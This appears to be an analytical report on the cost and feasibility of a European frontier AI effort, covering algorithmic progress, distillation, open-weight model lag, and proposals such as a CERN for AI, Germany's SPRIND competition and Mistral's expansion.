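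Reinforcement learning should be easier to distribute. Most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which separate sites can do without exchanging adjustments at every step. They can send the attempts and scores, which are small, to a central site that updates the model and occasionally sends back new parameters. Scattered chips are therefore becoming more useful as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the compute that once went almost entirely to pre-training.

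Andersson Lipcsey and Negele conclude that distributed training would help Europe substantially with electricity and politics. Utilities are more willing to supply several small sites than one that needs gigawatts, and applications can go through different national queues at once. Developers could also reduce the load at one site when the local grid is strained, which may free capacity for them elsewhere. More countries would get a data centre, so governments would have less reason to fight over one location. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which European countries already buy supercomputers together, could organise the work.

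However, distributed training does not add chips. A developer that used all 123,000 H100-equivalents in RAND's count for a hundred days, at 35% utilisation and with no loss from distance, could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than five times the estimated training compute of GPT-5 but less than that of Grok 4. The run would also leave no chips for anyone else. On the same assumptions, the 3.2 million H100-equivalents planned for 2030 would perform about 10²⁸ FLOP, twice what the trend implies for the largest training run in December 2026.

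## What makes catching up cheaper

Mistral used about as much compute for Large 4 in 2026 as it had for Large 2 in 2024, yet Large 4 is probably almost 30 ECI points better. Methods had improved, partly through other companies' work that Mistral could read about or download. A developer that accepts being some months behind pays much less than the leader paid for the same capability. The saving shrinks to nothing as the developer approaches the current frontier.

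### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Better methods, known as algorithmic progress, let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Most estimates of this progress also include the effect of better training data, because the two are hard to separate. If methods become three times as efficient, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what used to take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Researchers can measure how fast the compute needed for a given capability level falls by finding the models that reached that level over the years and comparing how much compute they used. They can also fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date. Data is scarce for both approaches because developers of leading models rarely disclose their compute.

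*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of the lower estimates of how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance. In one, the compute needed halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, and a study based on the falling price of open models found about threefold after removing the effect of cheaper chips. Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold, with a range from 2 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and estimates tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives the published range as 3- to 60-fold.

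The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls after the first model gets there, however inefficiently that model was trained. The weighted average is about a 60-fold reduction per year and the median is 16-fold. The author expects 20-fold for the following year. A reader on LessWrong objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drive the result, because Meta and xAI used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods.

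A follower can make the largest compute savings only when the leader it is catching up with used compute wastefully. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. In Epoch AI's data, it scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which was six and a half months older, with about one eighty-sixth of the training compute. GPT-5 was trained far more efficiently than Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 used about one eleventh of GPT-5's training compute and scored almost two points lower.

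Ho and colleagues measured progress at a fixed level of compute and found a median gain of about 0.4 a year in their original units, or roughly 10 ECI points, though individual results varied enormously. DeepSeek gained 13 points between V3 in December 2024 and V3.2 a year later, while its estimated training compute rose by only about a quarter. That estimate probably leaves out much of the reinforcement learning, so the real increase was larger.

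A small developer may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. By this account, most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. A company that trains small models would gain less from the same published idea than one that trains large models. The evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³.

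Cheaper chips add to the saving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year in computing power per dollar, and Epoch AI's estimates are 1.35 and 1.49. Together with threefold algorithmic progress, these gains make a fixed level of capability about four times cheaper to reach each year.

### The follower's discount

These rates give a rough price for a place behind the frontier. Suppose today's frontier run costs C, and the cost of frontier runs grows by a factor g each year. A frontier run L years ago then cost C / g^L. If the cost of repeating a fixed capability falls by a factor e each year, matching that old model today costs

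follower's cost = C / (g × e)^L

The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a given level of capability has fallen. If that cost falls threefold a year, which is a cautious assumption, matching the frontier of nine months ago costs about a sixth as much as a frontier training run today, and matching the frontier of eighteen months ago costs about a thirty-fourth as much. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed rate of decline.

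| Yearly fall in cost (e) | Nine months behind | Eighteen months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/19 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/34 |
| 4 | 1/7 | 1/52 |
| 10 | 1/14 | 1/207 |
| 20 | 1/24 | 1/586 |

If the most expensive training run of December 2026 costs almost $3 billion, as extrapolation from Grok 4 suggests, then training a model nine months behind the frontier should cost about $500 million with e at 3. Mistral probably spent $10 million to $20 million on Large 4, which was roughly eight to ten months behind. Even the highest values of e can't explain a difference that large. More likely, the $3 billion figure is the wrong starting point, because the most expensive runs, such as Grok 4's, haven't produced the best models.

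Training compute is a fairer basis for comparison. Large 4 took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including its last three weeks of training. If American models of the same level took about as much compute as GPT-5, Mistral matched them about nine months later with a third of the compute, which corresponds to a roughly fourfold efficiency gain per year (e ≈ 4). OpenAI hasn't disclosed its compute figures, so this is a guess, but it fits the lower estimates of algorithmic progress better than the higher ones.

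The growth rate g is uncertain for the same reason. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the compute behind the top-scoring model grew only 1.6-fold a year, and cheaper chips offset most of that. With g at 1.1 and e at 3, a model nine months behind the frontier costs two-fifths as much to train as the frontier model, and one eighteen months behind costs a sixth as much. The follower's discount is largest when the leaders' costs are growing fastest, but if those costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a follower paying a fixed fraction of them also pays 3.5 times as much each year.

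The formula covers only the final training run. It leaves out staff, the chips that serve users, and experiments. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent between $3.40 and $9.40 on experiments for every dollar they spent on final runs. At those ratios, a company that spent $500 million on a final run would spend another $1.7 billion to $4.7 billion on experiments. A follower can skip some experiments that the leader has already done, but the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai were followers and still used most of their research compute for experiments.

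### Published methods, open weights and distillation

The gap doesn't narrow just because old capabilities get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that if a new method makes everyone three times as efficient, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth. To catch up, a follower needs savings that the leader doesn't get.

Copying methods helps, because knowing that something works is valuable even without the details. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. Companies can also use academic research. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* traces one component of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to Gated Delta Networks, a more efficient way for a model to keep track of long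 texts, which academics introduced in late 2024. Moonshot says changes to design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2.

Even a follower that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run. The leaders can also learn from followers by reading Chinese papers and inspecting open models. Epoch AI doubts that copying gives followers enough of an advantage to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

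Open weights let a company skip pre-training. When Mistral released Medium 3.5 in April 2026, anyone could already download Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that scored about nine points higher. A European company could have adapted Kimi and had a better model than Europe's best within weeks. But it would not have learned how to pre-train a frontier model, and its next improvement would have depended on Moonshot continuing to publish weights. Companies do change their minds about publishing weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open models the path forward in 2024, yet Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in 2026.

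Distillation is the method most likely to help followers catch up. A developer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the good answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to produce similar text. Its own model then learns from worked solutions that the stronger model had to find by trial and error. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

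| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small models kept most of R1's skill at competition mathematics (MATH) but much less of its performance on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). For mathematics alone, distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of more than 100. Epoch AI thinks a several-fold reduction is more realistic across a broad set of abilities, but calls its evidence patchy. One of its better examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation explains only part of this result.

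Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of training on Claude's outputs, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against Moonshot, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. Interconnects argues that Kimi K3 is too good for distillation to have contributed more than a little. The accusations and this argument could both be right, since a lab still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that handles many kinds of work.

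This saving also depends on access to the stronger model. American companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described new defences against distillation in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, DeepSeek is already having difficulty with such measures. A European lab can still distil openly downloadable models, but these are months behind the strongest ones.

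### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million bought

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. It reported that training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China under US export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $5.6 million, which many commentators took to be the cost of a frontier model.

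DeepSeek states in its report that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments. The sum also excludes salaries and the purchase of the cluster. At $50,000 each, including servers and networking, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $100 million. If DeepSeek divided its research computing as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, it would have spent another $19 million to $53 million on experiments and other work for V3.

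Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about an eleventh as much as Llama 3.1-405B, and scores V3 four points higher. Both models were trained on about the same number of tokens, so almost all of the difference in compute comes from the number of parameters used for each token, which is 37 billion in V3 and 405 billion in Llama, a dense model.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) names three techniques behind this:

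- Mixture-of-experts models tend to send too many tokens to a few favourite experts, so the rest learn little. DeepSeek adjusted each expert's chance of selection during training according to how busy it was, which spread the work without distorting what the model learned.
- A model normally stores a large set of numbers for every earlier token so that it can refer back to it. Multi-head latent attention compresses them, which mainly saves memory when the model serves users or generates attempts for reinforcement learning.
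- In multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict the token after the next one as well, so it gets more out of each passage of text.

DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total to train, while a speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. Part of that tenfold difference comes from ordinary progress, and DeepSeek also had the advantage of knowing that OpenAI's approach worked. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that V3 reached the level of GPT-4o on its benchmarks only seven months after GPT-4o's release, and that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. The second claim is surely too strong, but R1 had few of the agentic skills that businesses now pay for.

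DeepSeek is good evidence that a prospective European entrant could afford the final training run, but much weaker evidence that entry is cheap, because DeepSeek already had the chips, staff and several earlier models when it began the run.

### How far open-weight models trail

Nearly all the leading open-weight models come from companies with less compute than the American leaders, so their lag indicates how well the cheaper methods work. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that these models had trailed the best closed models by an average of three months since January 2023. Its average for January to May 2026 was four months. Both figures are lower than the seven-month average for China, partly because they are based on a more generous test of when one model has caught up with another.

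*How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and measured the delay between a closed model passing each score threshold and the first open model passing it. The delay was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. It was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Some of the difference between public and private benchmarks may be artificial, because testers often use outside hosts that may run open models badly, and OpenAI has access to most of the questions in one of the private benchmarks.

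Government testers' results fall in the same range. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. In cybersecurity, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the best open model of June 2026 four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a cybersecurity lag of six to seven months in October.

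Cloutier and colleagues see a much more favourable trend, with the time to catch up halving in each era of AI. An open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent. But they measure the time followers take to match the model that opened an era, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. Followers can therefore copy each breakthrough faster than the last and still be just as far behind the newest model.

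*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest figures, putting Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. But three months can now be a wide gap. K3.1 Pro scored 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Whether money decides the outcome

In February 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company existed to be the most capital-efficient in AI. The Austrian newspaper Der Standard reported that year that Mistral's best model had cost less than $20 million to train, compared with more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

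Mistral kept its training runs cheap, but Chinese companies became more efficient still.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 128.1 |
| Mistral Large 2, updated | November 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 128.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 132.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

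The first three scores come from an October 2025 version of Epoch AI's data and the last two from a 2026 version. The two versions sometimes differ by three to five points for the same model, so only scores from the same version are closely comparable. DeepSeek trained V3 with a sixth of the compute Mistral used for Large 2, and got a better model a month after Mistral's update. Chinese companies did this under American restrictions on the chips they could buy, and some had small budgets. Mistral's 2025 funding round raised several times the $216 million that Z.ai spent on research computing in a year, so a lack of money doesn't explain why Mistral fell behind Chinese companies.

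At the end of 2025, Meta had about a hundred times as much computing power as Mistral's Large 4 cluster, yet in February 2026 it was slightly further behind the frontier than Mistral. Meta used very little of that hardware for its best released model, Llama 4 Maverick, which took only about a tenth of the compute of Mistral's Large 2. It also reportedly discussed abandoning the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth. Google had money too, yet in July 2026 Interconnects ranked its best available model seventh among developers, well below Kimi K3.

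Talent accounts for some of the gap. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leaders can therefore usually hire whom they want. Meta recovered within a year of a very expensive hiring campaign. But DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did well while paying lower salaries, and Mistral's founders came from two of the best laboratories in the world. Mistral is more likely to be short of experienced people than of good ones.

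How a company organises its work seems to matter at least as much, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. After a visit to Moonshot AI, Interconnects credited the company's results to an unusually strong culture and a narrow focus on catching up, which is cheaper than inventing the next approach. Chinese companies also had fewer users to serve until recently, so more of their chips were free for training. Mistral has had fewer chips to divide between its customers and its research.

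Good organisation can't fully make up for a lack of compute. Mistral's chief scientist says most Chinese labs have two to three times as many chips as Mistral, enough to run more experiments and release models more often. Epoch AI concludes that distillation and copying narrow a tenfold compute gap by several times but probably don't close it. That fits events in late 2026, when Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases after Washington tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

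## What a European effort would look like, and the case against one

The cost of a European frontier effort depends mostly on how far behind the leading labs its backers would let it be. Matching OpenAI and Anthropic at every release would take tens of billions of dollars a year for research computing alone, but a lab that only had to beat the best Chinese open-weight models could probably manage on a small fraction of that. Politicians and researchers have proposed a public institute, a competition for new methods and more support for Mistral, but they rarely say how far behind the result could be and still count as a success.

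### How close is close enough

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what it costs to keep up with the frontier. The company spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, and in the first half of 2026 at least 66% of its computing spending went on training, research and internal use. If that share still holds, those uses cost about $26 billion a year.

A lab that accepted a six-month lag would benefit from cheaper chips and better methods. If frontier costs grow 3.5-fold a year and the cost of a fixed capability falls threefold a year, the lag cuts the bill by a factor of 3.2. If frontier costs are hardly growing, the factor is only 1.8. Dividing Anthropic's $26 billion by these factors gives $8–14 billion a year. This range may be too low, because the discount applies to final training runs and experiments may not get cheaper as quickly.

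Chinese companies' budgets indicate the cost of building the best open-weight model. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in a year between 2024 and 2025. If their budgets have since grown three- to fourfold a year, as the leading American companies' budgets have, each now spends between $1 billion and $3.5 billion.

| Accepted lag | Research computing per year | Closest European proposal |
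|---|---|---|
| Level with the frontier | about $26 billion | none |
| Six months | $8–14 billion | "CERN for AI" with its full budget |
| Best open-weight model | $1–3.5 billion | Mistral's own expansion |

Beating the best open-weight model is the cheapest of these goals, but not the least demanding. That model was about three months behind the frontier in early December 2026 on the Artificial Analysis index, so beating it would also satisfy the six-month test. Chinese labs reached that level cheaply by copying, distilling and paying lower salaries. The target also depends on Chinese policy. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, a European lab would mainly have to beat Amazon's Ergo, which was almost six months behind.

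Mistral Large 4 lags by roughly eight to ten months and trails several Chinese open-weight models, so it meets none of the three standards.

### A CERN for AI

The most ambitious proposal is a public institute modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries run together. In early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations drew up a detailed design, *Building CERN for AI*, which puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, or $12–14 billion a year.

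When CFG first proposed that budget for the institute, it was more than twice the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Two years later, the same budget is about half of what Anthropic spends on training, research and internal use. Restoring the original ratio would take over $60 billion a year.

CFG wants part of the institute to follow the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency. Programme directors would choose ambitious goals and fund outside teams in universities and companies to pursue them. ARPA-style agencies avoid hiring permanent researchers so they can drop a failing idea and move the money elsewhere. This approach suits early research but not the training of a large model, which needs a stable team that shares code and results every day and can keep them secret. CFG would therefore also add permanent in-house teams for work that needs close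 collaboration or security.

Member countries would keep final control through a board of representatives, and two independent expert boards would check the institute's mission and its decisions on scaling and releasing systems. CFG suggests starting with the EU, its partners in the European Economic Area, and trusted countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It recommends setting up the institute as a Joint Undertaking under Article 187 of the EU's founding treaty, like EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and companies. The institute could also earn some by licensing technology and renting out computing power.

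The design is poorly suited to producing a frontier model soon. CFG asks for an institute that can push the limits of AI "one day", not necessarily from the start. The institute would also work on AI reliability, applications for social problems, and new hardware. If half the budget went to those, $6–7 billion a year would remain, less than the estimated cost of staying six months behind the frontier.

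CFG expected newcomers to have a better chance because DeepSeek had just shown how much reinforcement learning could do with modest resources. That was reasonable in January 2025, but much of this advantage had disappeared by late 2026.

CFG also argues that European companies adopt AI slowly because they lack trustworthy systems built in Europe. It cites a finding by the consultancy Deloitte that organisations are 24% more likely to adopt AI if they consider its results reliable. But that finding applies to reliable AI from any country. A hospital worried about wrong diagnoses would not be reassured by a European model that makes more mistakes than an American one.

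Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for a CERN for AI. The Commission has since put its money into AI Factories and gigafactories, which provide computing power to many users but don't employ a team to build a model. CFG notes that chip spending for each AI Factory is capped at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 Nvidia GB200s.

### Germany's bet on new methods

Germany is running a much smaller programme with a different aim. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, launched a €125 million competition called Next Frontier AI in spring 2026. It has three stages, which last 24 months in total (Calea Europeană, *Germania lansează o competiție de 125 milioane de euro*).

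| Stage | Teams, at most | Maximum per team | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| Second | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| Third | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

A team that reaches the end receives at most €26.5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, this would rent enough H100s for about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly one training run the size of Large 4's, with nothing left for salaries. Večernji list's *Europa više ne želi ovisiti o Americi* quotes Jano Costard, who runs the competition, as saying that Europe can't compete with today's Anthropic and has to create new paradigms, with capabilities that current methods can't provide. SPRIND wants to develop such ideas far enough that private investors see their potential and put in billions.

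A team's first-stage funding is large enough to test an idea. If the team spent only a quarter of it on computing, it could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. In published experiments at less than a ten-millionth of that scale, the Transformer was 26 times as efficient as the older LSTM. A new method with a comparable advantage should therefore be detectable well before the money runs out.

Keeping the advantage would be harder. DeepSeek, with far fewer chips than OpenAI, released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first one. An American lab that learned of a successful European method could immediately apply it with a hundred times as much hardware. A European team would have to keep the method secret while raising billions from investors who want to see it work. The bet could still succeed if the method depended on something the Americans lack. Costard mentions industrial data and manufacturing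 expertise, which might give Europe an advantage in factories but wouldn't obviously produce a better general-purpose model.

Other parts of the German government have set more modest goals. In August 2026, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the gap between European models and the leading American and Chinese ones was too large, and called third or fourth place in the world a good interim goal. The news agency dts concluded in *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026) that Germany had apparently given up on a true top position. Third place is a weak target because reaching it doesn't require being close to second. Mistral already had the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China when it released Large 4.

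On 2 November, a German government taskforce presented a broader plan with 18 measures, which dts summarises in *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor*. Germany wants to secure access to the world's leading models and strengthen European alternatives, mainly by working more closely with France and Canada. It expects German companies to do best with highly specialised industrial models. The state would also become an "anchor customer", buying from European AI companies early so that they can enter the market.

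### Letting Mistral grow

Private growth is the only approach that has already produced a large general-purpose model. Mistral's site near Paris will have 3.6 times as many chips as the Large 4 cluster, which the company's chief scientist says is more than most Chinese labs have. Mistral should therefore have enough chips to build the best open-weight model in 2027, unless the Chinese labs expand just as quickly or Mistral gives most of the new chips to customers.

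Staying six months behind the frontier would be much harder to afford. It would cost $8–14 billion a year, enough to use up Mistral's record €3 billion funding round in three to five months.

Governments can help by buying more from Mistral, but a ministry buying an office assistant is paying for a useful product, and a smaller model may do the job at a higher profit for Mistral. The company's managers could reasonably decide to stay a year behind the leading US models. A government that wanted to limit the lag to a particular length would have to pay for the training run directly or make meeting that limit a condition of investment.

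The Commission has taken a looser approach with its Frontier AI Initiative, announced in October 2025 as part of a strategy for wider AI use. The initiative is meant to bring together Europe's leading AI companies and researchers. Cooperation could reduce duplicated work, but Europe has so few labs that there is little duplication to remove, and bringing them together does not by itself give any of them a larger computing cluster.

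### The case for staying below the frontier

Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel argued in October 2024 that it would be a mistake for the EU to try to reach the frontier, first because of the cost. He estimated that Meta's most advanced computing centre had 600,000 chips, which would cost $18 billion at $30,000 each. EuroHPC's budget for 2021 to 2027 was €7 billion. He reasoned that new chips make old ones obsolete in less than a year, so bringing all nine EuroHPC supercomputers up to Meta's level would cost $162 billion a year.

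This calculation is far too pessimistic. The 600,000 chips were probably Meta's whole stock rather than one site's, since the Amazon campus that was the world's largest known AI site until Colossus 2 has only about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Europe would also need one such site, not nine. Martens cites a depreciation rate of 140% from Cottier and colleagues, but their method gives about 28% a year. The error may have arisen because a 28% fall equals 0.14 orders of magnitude. At 28%, $18 billion of chips would lose about $5 billion in the first year, a thirtieth of Martens's total.

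His forecast that training a single frontier model would cost $60 billion by 2030 has held up better. Extrapolating from Grok 4's training cost at the slower and faster published growth rates gives a range of $24 billion to $129 billion by the end of 2029. If costs rise that far, even the largest American companies may have to share them, as Martens pointed out.

Martens also argued that a European developer would struggle to earn enough revenue, whatever the price of chips. Training a model is a large fixed cost, so its developer needs a very large market to recover it. Microsoft can add a model to its office software, Google to its search engine and Meta to its advertising system, but Europe has no companies with comparable outlets. He wrote that public money could make up for a lack of investors but not a lack of customers. A European start-up would therefore end up relying on the American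 companies it was meant to replace to sell its model.

Anthropic's growth has since weakened this argument. The company owns no search engine, office suite or advertising network, yet its annualised revenue grew about eighty-fold in less than two years. A company with a good enough model can evidently build its own market. But Anthropic had one of the best models, and part of its sales go through American cloud platforms. A lab that is nine months behind has to rely more on existing customers and distributors, so Martens' point still applies to Mistral.

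Martens also doubted that public computers could support a business. A start-up that trains a model on a public machine still needs chips to serve its customers, and more if the product succeeds. If the operator charges market prices, the start-up gains little, but charging less would compete unfairly with private cloud companies and require someone to decide which firms get the subsidy. The EU's rules for sharing its supercomputers with companies didn't settle this. Martens also recalled Gaia-X, an earlier EU-backed attempt to create an alternative to American cloud services, which attracted few users.

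Finally, Martens argued that the economic gains from AI come from companies using it to raise productivity in accounting, design or maintenance. Most of these uses need a smaller model adapted to the task. Such models are cheap to build from existing ones, and developers were already releasing more than a dozen an hour in 2024. He therefore wanted the EU to make its AI rules clear and easy to follow, deepen its venture capital market and let European start-ups work with American companies.

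Prices in 2026 support him here. A European manufacturer satisfied with Large 4's capability would save money by buying OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. But demand for Anthropic's expensive models exceeded its capacity for much of the year, so many businesses do see a benefit in having the best model. Those businesses can buy it without Europe building one, as long as the seller is free to sell to them.

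### What independence would have to be worth

Martens accepts that staying below the frontier leaves Europe somewhat dependent on American companies, and he calls the subsidy for a European alternative the price of geopolitical independence. He uses a hypothetical example to show how high that price could be. If the digital industry makes up a tenth of the economy and its AI raises productivity by 3% in the other nine-tenths, total output rises by 2.7%. If the industry keeps half of that gain, it would need an economy of more than €70 trillion to recover a €1 trillion investment within a year. That is about the size of the EU, the United States and the other advanced economies combined.

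The €1 trillion is the cost of the entire frontier industry, which a European project wouldn't have to pay. On the same assumptions, an effort costing €11 billion a year would break even in an economy of about €800 billion, smaller than that of the Netherlands. But this calculation overstates the project's value, because Europe can get nearly all of the 2.7% from American and Chinese models. While those remain available, a European model six months behind adds very little. Its value lies mostly in the losses it would prevent if they became unavailable.

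Spending €11 billion a year on a European model can be treated as an insurance premium against losing access to foreign ones. The EU's economy is worth roughly €18 trillion a year, so a 2.7% gain is about €490 billion. If a year without foreign frontier models destroyed that whole gain and the European model could replace it, the chance of such a year would have to be above about 2% for the spending to pay off. If companies could fall back on models they had already downloaded and lost only a tenth of the gain, the chance would have to be above 22%. The case for a publicly funded lab therefore depends less on what AI is worth than on how likely a cut-off is and how good the alternatives would be.

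### The Commission's position

Von der Leyen came close to Martens' view in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026. She told the European Parliament, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*), because she believed Europe could still draw the greatest value from it. A year earlier, she had called European AI essential to the continent's future independence.

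Von der Leyen compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented and printers across Western Europe then mastered, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). The comparison leaves out who controls the technology. A printer in Venice owned the press and could copy its design, whereas a company that uses Claude or GPT sends its requests to machines that someone else can switch off.

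Von der Leyen still said in the speech that Europe needs AI capabilities of its own, particularly for national security, as well as more computing power and new ways to combine public and private money, but she gave no figures. Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reports that she also backed the American developers' calls to slow down the most advanced models and offered to host talks about it, which put her at odds with President Trump. A slowdown would make it easier for Europe to catch up, though she argued for it on safety grounds.

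Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface took a position between von der Leyen's and that of the advocates of catching up. She told Soares and Jahangir that Europe doesn't need to win the race to build larger models, but does need enough technical depth to keep its advantage in applications. Experience at the frontier builds up, including the skill to judge other people's systems. By that reasoning, Europe should keep at least one team that trains large models, even if its models are never the best.

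On 30 November, von der Leyen put more weight on catching up. She said that Europe may be behind in building frontier models and that "we need to speed up here". Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* also quotes her warning that reliance on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others". The two statements are consistent if she wants European models as a safeguard and expects most of the economic benefit to come from using AI. But she set no target for how good the models should be.

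Her special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented ten initiatives at the same event. One would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity from about 5% today to 15%. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, Europe's capacity would have to grow 3.4-fold a year to reach that share by 2030. The Europe 2031 forecast, which counts announced projects, shows the share peaking at 8% in 2028. Germany's taskforce wants the country's AI data centre capacity to quadruple between 2025 and 2030, but Germany's share of the world total would still fall unless global growth slowed sharply.

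### Access to other people's models

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argues that Europe cannot safely build on models from elsewhere, even open ones, because that leaves price and access under foreign control. He has a commercial interest in this argument, since governments that agree with him will tend to buy from Mistral.

He is clearly right about closed models, because the developer sets the price and decides who may use the model, and the developer's government can overrule those decisions. His argument is weaker for models with open weights. Nobody can recall a model that a European company has already downloaded, and competition among hosts keeps the price of running it down. The foreign developer controls only whether there will be a next version, though that matters a good deal while the frontier is moving so fast.

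In the same September speech, von der Leyen announced a European corporation to buy and stockpile critical raw materials, many of which come mainly from China (von der Leyen, 2026, *State of the Union 2026 Address*). Europe could similarly keep copies of the best open-weight models and enough chips to run them. This would cost far less than training a model and would cover a sudden loss of access for some months.

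Europe suddenly lost access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, when the US government limited foreign access to them. Artificial Analysis listed one of them, Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model on its index, as unavailable to users that month. The interruption seems to have been short, since WebDev Arena ranked Fable 5 alongside new models in July, and Anthropic had released two newer versions by early December.

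European governments took the risk seriously. Germany's National Security Council discussed advanced AI models in July. Afterwards, a digital ministry spokesman called access to the most powerful models a basic strategic factor and said European companies and security agencies had to be able to rely on it, according to dts in *Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle*. The taskforce warned in November that countries that don't build the technology in time will depend on other people's decisions, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitalgipfel* (2026).

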